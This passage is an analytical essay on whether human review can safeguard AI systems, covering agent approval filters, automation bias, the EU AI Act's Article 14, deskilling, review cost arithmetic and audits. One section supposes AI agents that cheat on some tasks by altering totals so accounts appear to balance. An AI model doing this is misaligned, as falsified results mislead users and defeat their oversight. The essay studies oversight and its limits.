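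A filter might help a human supervisor by leaving fewer requests to review. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous, and asks about every one, only one request in 200 concerns a dangerous action, and the supervisor is unlikely to read them all closely. A filter with the error rates above would flag about eight actions, four of them dangerous. The supervisor would have good reason to read each of those eight, but the fifth dangerous action would go through unseen. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse for someone who does examine every request.

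Fewer and better-timed requests therefore look promising, in line with the suggestion by Buçinca and colleagues to interrupt people only when it is likely to improve the decision. But Anthropic tested how well the filter sorts actions and did not test how well people judge the requests that remain.

Approvals also protect against only some kinds of failure. They can stop an agent from deleting files or sending private data to the wrong place, but they would have done little for the participants in Ma and colleagues' study. The agent read a file, added a column and trained a model. Each step was harmless, and a careful supervisor could have approved them all without realising that the circular label made the result meaningless.

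### Starting again with a new agent

A user who has worked with one agent for months may have a good idea of when to check it, but that knowledge may not carry over to another agent. Two agents could look equally capable even though one cheats on 1% of an analyst's tasks and the other on 5%, for example by changing a total to make the accounts balance.

She would learn only slowly from her own experience which agent she has. The first agent would get through 30 tasks without cheating 74% of the time, and the second 21% of the time. Thirty clean results would be some evidence that she has the first, but if she was equally likely to have been given either, there would still be a more than one in five chance that she has the second, which cheats five times as often. She would also have to recognise cheating when it happened, which is difficult because an altered total is designed to look right.

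Biswas and colleagues found that people carry their beliefs about an assistant from one task to the next. If the analyst does the same when her company replaces the model, she will start out trusting the new one as much as she had learned to trust the old one. The screen may look the same, so unless someone tells her about the switch, she has no reason to go back to checking the work as closely as she did when the old model was new to her.

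## Can human review serve as a safeguard?

Many laws and company policies let an AI system influence important decisions as long as a person reviews its output. They rely on the reviewer to catch its errors. If she doesn't, everyone involved believes the organisation is protected when it isn't.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that staff may depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful". An organisation can easily get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve every result without reading it. Requiring meaningful review is meant to prevent this, but none of the seven documents sets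 a standard for what counts as meaningful. Green also found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. When they did mention research, they usually did so to express doubts about people's ability to do this.

### What European law asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or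 over-relying" on a system's output.

Awareness is a modest goal, which a company might think it had met by adding a slide about automation bias to a training course. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A provider can write a warning, but the deployer decides how quickly reviewers have to work through cases. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't specify how much time they need.

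Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police and border authorities.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Companies that put a system on the market before the relevant date generally won't have to comply unless they later change its design significantly, though a separate rule covers systems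 that public authorities use.

Regulators will then have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but someone has to give reviewers cases with known errors and watch what they do to find out whether they would press it at the right moment.

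### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The classic argument against relying on a human monitor comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. Bainbridge noticed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. One of these tasks is noticing when the automation has gone wrong.

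People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

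Automation can also hide its own failures. A controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings normal until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Language models do badly by this standard, because a contract summary that omits a penalty clause reads as smoothly as one that includes it.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it can hardly expect a human to judge which of the computer's decisions to accept. She calls this "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to check a path through a maze than to find one, and easier to confirm that a clause is on the page a tool cited than to search for it. The objection is strongest when the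 reviewer has the same information as the system, less skill at using it, and no quick way to verify the result.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments of the following decades in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They describe complacency as poor monitoring that arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. The analyst makes an error of omission if her tool reports no penalty clause and she therefore doesn't look for one. She makes an error of commission if she copies the wrong delivery date from the tool even though the contract in front of her gives the right one. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions to verify the output prevented automation bias. These findings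 are discouraging for a law that relies on making reviewers aware of the problem.

More recent experiments suggest that how strong the bias is depends heavily on the circumstances. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of checking an answer all affect how far people over-rely on a system. Explanations tended to make systems more acceptable to users but often failed to make decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Putting more effort into verification made people less complacent.

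Romeo and Conti searched specifically for studies of over-reliance and cognitive bias, and they excluded conference papers, where HCI researchers publish much of their work. Their review is therefore more useful for identifying what worsens automation bias than for estimating how common it is.

### Losing the ability to check

A reviewer needs the skills to do the work herself, and reviewing may not maintain them. Bainbridge describes how an experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice keeps overshooting. An expert who has spent years only monitoring may have become a novice again. She will also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had learned by running the process manually, which the next generation would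 never have done.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible example from medicine. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, but doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

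If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it very quickly. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, and the clinics did far more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they reviewed its output. It is still relevant to review, because a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is less likely to notice one that the AI has missed.

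Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In an office, the analyst could read one contract in 20 without opening the AI's summary. This takes time, and the better the tool is, the more wasteful it will seem. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get so little practice.

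### When errors are rare

Suppose a tool compares 1,000 invoices a month with supplier contracts, and an analyst has to approve every result. Twenty results are wrong. She catches 60% of these errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct results. The company then buys a better tool that gets only two results wrong. She now sees an error once in 500 results, pays less attention, and catches only 30% of the errors.

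| | 20 errors in 1,000 | 2 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she stops | 12 | 0.6 |
| Errors that pass | 8 | 1.4 |
| Good results she rejects | 49 | about 50 |
| Good results rejected for each error stopped | about 4 | about 83 |

With the new, better tool, she stops about one error every seven weeks. If each result takes six minutes, she spends 100 hours a month reviewing. That comes to about eight hours for each error stopped with the old tool and 167 hours with the new one.

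The drop from 60% to 30% is invented, but experiments show a similar effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Whether review is worth doing depends on what the errors cost. It pays for itself if

e × d × H > (1 − e) × f × K + c

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, H the harm each one would have done, f the share of good outputs she rejects, K the cost of rejecting one, and c the cost of reviewing one output. Even if her time were free, the analyst's work on the better tool would be worthwhile only if a wrong result did more than 83 times as much harm as a needless rejection. An overpaid invoice probably doesn't meet that test, but a missed cancer might.

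The table probably overstates her needless rejections, because people who expect few errors tend to reject less of everything. If they fell to 1%, she would reject about ten good results a month, or 17 for each error she stopped.

The company is also safer with the better tool, because only 1.4 errors a month get through, down from eight, even though its reviewer now contributes almost nothing. But it would be in trouble if it had bought the tool, or used it for riskier payments, because it assumed she would catch the tool's errors.

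### Cover for a flawed system

Green thinks this happens often in government. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, instead of showing that the algorithm is good enough.

His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the score is useful only if it can change a sentence, and in that case it needs to be accurate.

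The contradiction is less complete than he suggests, since a score could reasonably influence some sentences without having influenced this one. His stronger criticism is that the court relied on judges' discretion to make up for the tool's possible errors and biases, but had little reason to think judges could recognise them. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override such tools to detain people the tools recommend releasing, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

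Austria's public employment service took a similar position on an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. It praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected, it called the result only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

These examples show how officials use human oversight to defend an algorithm, but not how many agencies would have given up their algorithms without that defence. Green also overstates how consistently reviewers fail. He treats the child-welfare screeners who overrode many faulty scores as an exception, but Grimon and Mills later found that children had fewer injuries when social workers could consult a risk score. Still, his case doesn't depend on reviewers always failing. He wants agencies to produce evidence that review works before they rely on it, which is reasonable given how much the results vary.

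Green has another objection, which does not depend on how well reviewers perform. He believes that some uses of AI, such as facial recognition by the police, are unjust however accurate they are, and that a perfect reviewer would make them worse by making them harder to oppose. People who disagree with him about police surveillance will not find this persuasive, but he is right that whether someone will check the results is a separate question from whether the system should be used.

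### Who gets the blame

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the case to introduce a term for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

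Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and doing too little to counter its drivers' complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but Bainbridge had said that nobody could keep doing that kind of job well for long.

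Elish's fullest example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so operators judged it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the coverage diverted attention from the designers of the control room and from managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters.

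Company leaders can also do this deliberately. Green reports that Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" detective work.

Elish chose her cases to explain an idea, so they don't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. Reviewers can also take too little responsibility, like the worker in Zuboff's book who reasoned that the computer would be responsible if he followed its instructions. A fair judgement has to consider what the reviewer could have done. Suppose the analyst's company allows her 20 hours a month for the 1,000 invoices, or 72 seconds each. If a proper check takes six minutes, most of the errors she misses result from the company's decision about her hours, no matter who signed the approval.

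### What a reviewer needs

Cases where human review has worked well suggest that reviewers need time, which the lung specialists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study had more of than the breast specialists. Reviewers also seem to need information that the system doesn't have, such as what the hotline staff in Allegheny County had heard on the calls.

Reviewers also need enough authority to disagree without suffering for it, which some of the same hotline staff felt they didn't have. Finally, they need feedback, because a reviewer who never finds out which of her approvals were mistakes can't learn from them. Bainbridge argues that people acquire a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. These workplaces differed in many ways at once, so they are better evidence for the whole list of needs than for any single one.

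Independence matters most when organisations add a second reviewer, as Article 14 requires for remote identification. Suppose two people check each of the analyst's original 1,000 results, and the company acts only on those that both approve. If each independently misses 40% of the errors, both will miss only 16%, so about three errors will pass instead of eight. Needless rejections will nearly double, from 49 to 96. But if both reviewers find the same errors hard to see, or if each relaxes because the other is also checking, the company could pay for a second reviewer and catch few additional errors.

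Green would make agencies test these arrangements before adopting an algorithm. Researchers would first study how lay people work with the algorithm in a laboratory, because that is quick and cheap, and then study the staff who would use it. The agency would publish the results and its reasons for wanting the algorithm, and an elected body or the public would have to approve. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. If a decision follows clear rules and the algorithm is reliable, Green would let the algorithm run with little human involvement, since too much could make the results worse. He would leave a decision to people if it calls for discretion and the algorithm is unreliable.

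This would replace an assumption with evidence, but the evidence may go out of date. An agency could test for a year how its staff work with one model, and the supplier could then replace it with another that makes different mistakes. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm after they adopt it. That may be the more important half of his proposal, because models now change every few months.

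### Checking the checkers

One way to monitor reviewers is to plant errors. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags, then tell the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was planted. If the analyst's company planted 20 errors in a month when its better tool made two real ones, she would see an error about once in 46 cases instead of once in 500. If that brought her detection rate back to 60%, she would catch 1.2 real errors a month instead of 0.6.

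The company would also learn roughly how good she is. If she caught 12 of the 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, since operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers promptly which errors were planted should reduce that risk. A harder problem is that people can plant only the errors they have thought of. In Ma and colleagues' study, no participant who ended up with a circular label noticed it, and a manager who didn't know about label leakage wouldn't have tested for it.

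Companies can also take a random sample of tasks and have someone redo them without seeing the AI's answers. This works well for detecting that a tool has broken, but poorly for finding rare errors. If an update makes the tool wrong 20% of the time, the chance that a sample of 50 contains no errors is about one in 70,000. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, that chance is 36%. Sampling also gives staff some of the unaided practice that Bainbridge recommended, and it takes far less time than reviewing everything.

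An appeal brings in someone who knows things that neither the algorithm nor the reviewer does. A woman refused a loan because of an incorrect income figure will spot the mistake if the bank shows her the figure. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey give people the right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. Green objects that the harm has already happened by the time someone appeals, that many people don't know they can appeal or don't have the time, and that the person who hears the appeal may be no better at judging the algorithm than anyone else. People also challenge decisions that hurt them, so a bank that learned only from appeals would hear about the loans it wrongly refused but not about those it wrongly granted.

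### Trusting the auditor

Most people affected by an AI system never see it or review its output. In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles and John Richards argue that the public therefore decides whether to trust AI in general, rather than judging each system separately. People board aeroplanes without examining the engines because they believe that somebody competent sets the standards, inspects the aircraft and punishes airlines that break the rules. Knowles and Richards attribute public distrust of AI largely to the lack of comparable institutions. On this view, publishing technical documents about a model does little to reassure the public directly, but it gives auditors something to check.

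Their argument is theoretical, and it focuses more on what would make people trust AI than on whether they should. Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust also applies to institutions. If an auditor would approve a system whether or not it was safe, public trust based on that approval is unwarranted, even if the system is safe.

The largest American AI companies have promised outside audits. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the American government's new name for AI). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised to have an internal team and an outside auditor overseeing the safety of its models by the end of December. They are to set minimum standards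 for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by the same date.

These commitments are voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay the firm that judges it, and two companies could pass very different audits. The auditors will examine whether developers' own controls work, such as those meant to stop a model from breaking into other computer systems. They won't examine the sort of oversight that Article 14 covers, such as whether a bank's staff notice when that model misreads a loan application.

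Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm is broken also applies to auditors. An auditor could partly answer it by planting faults in a company's systems and publishing how many the company's controls caught.
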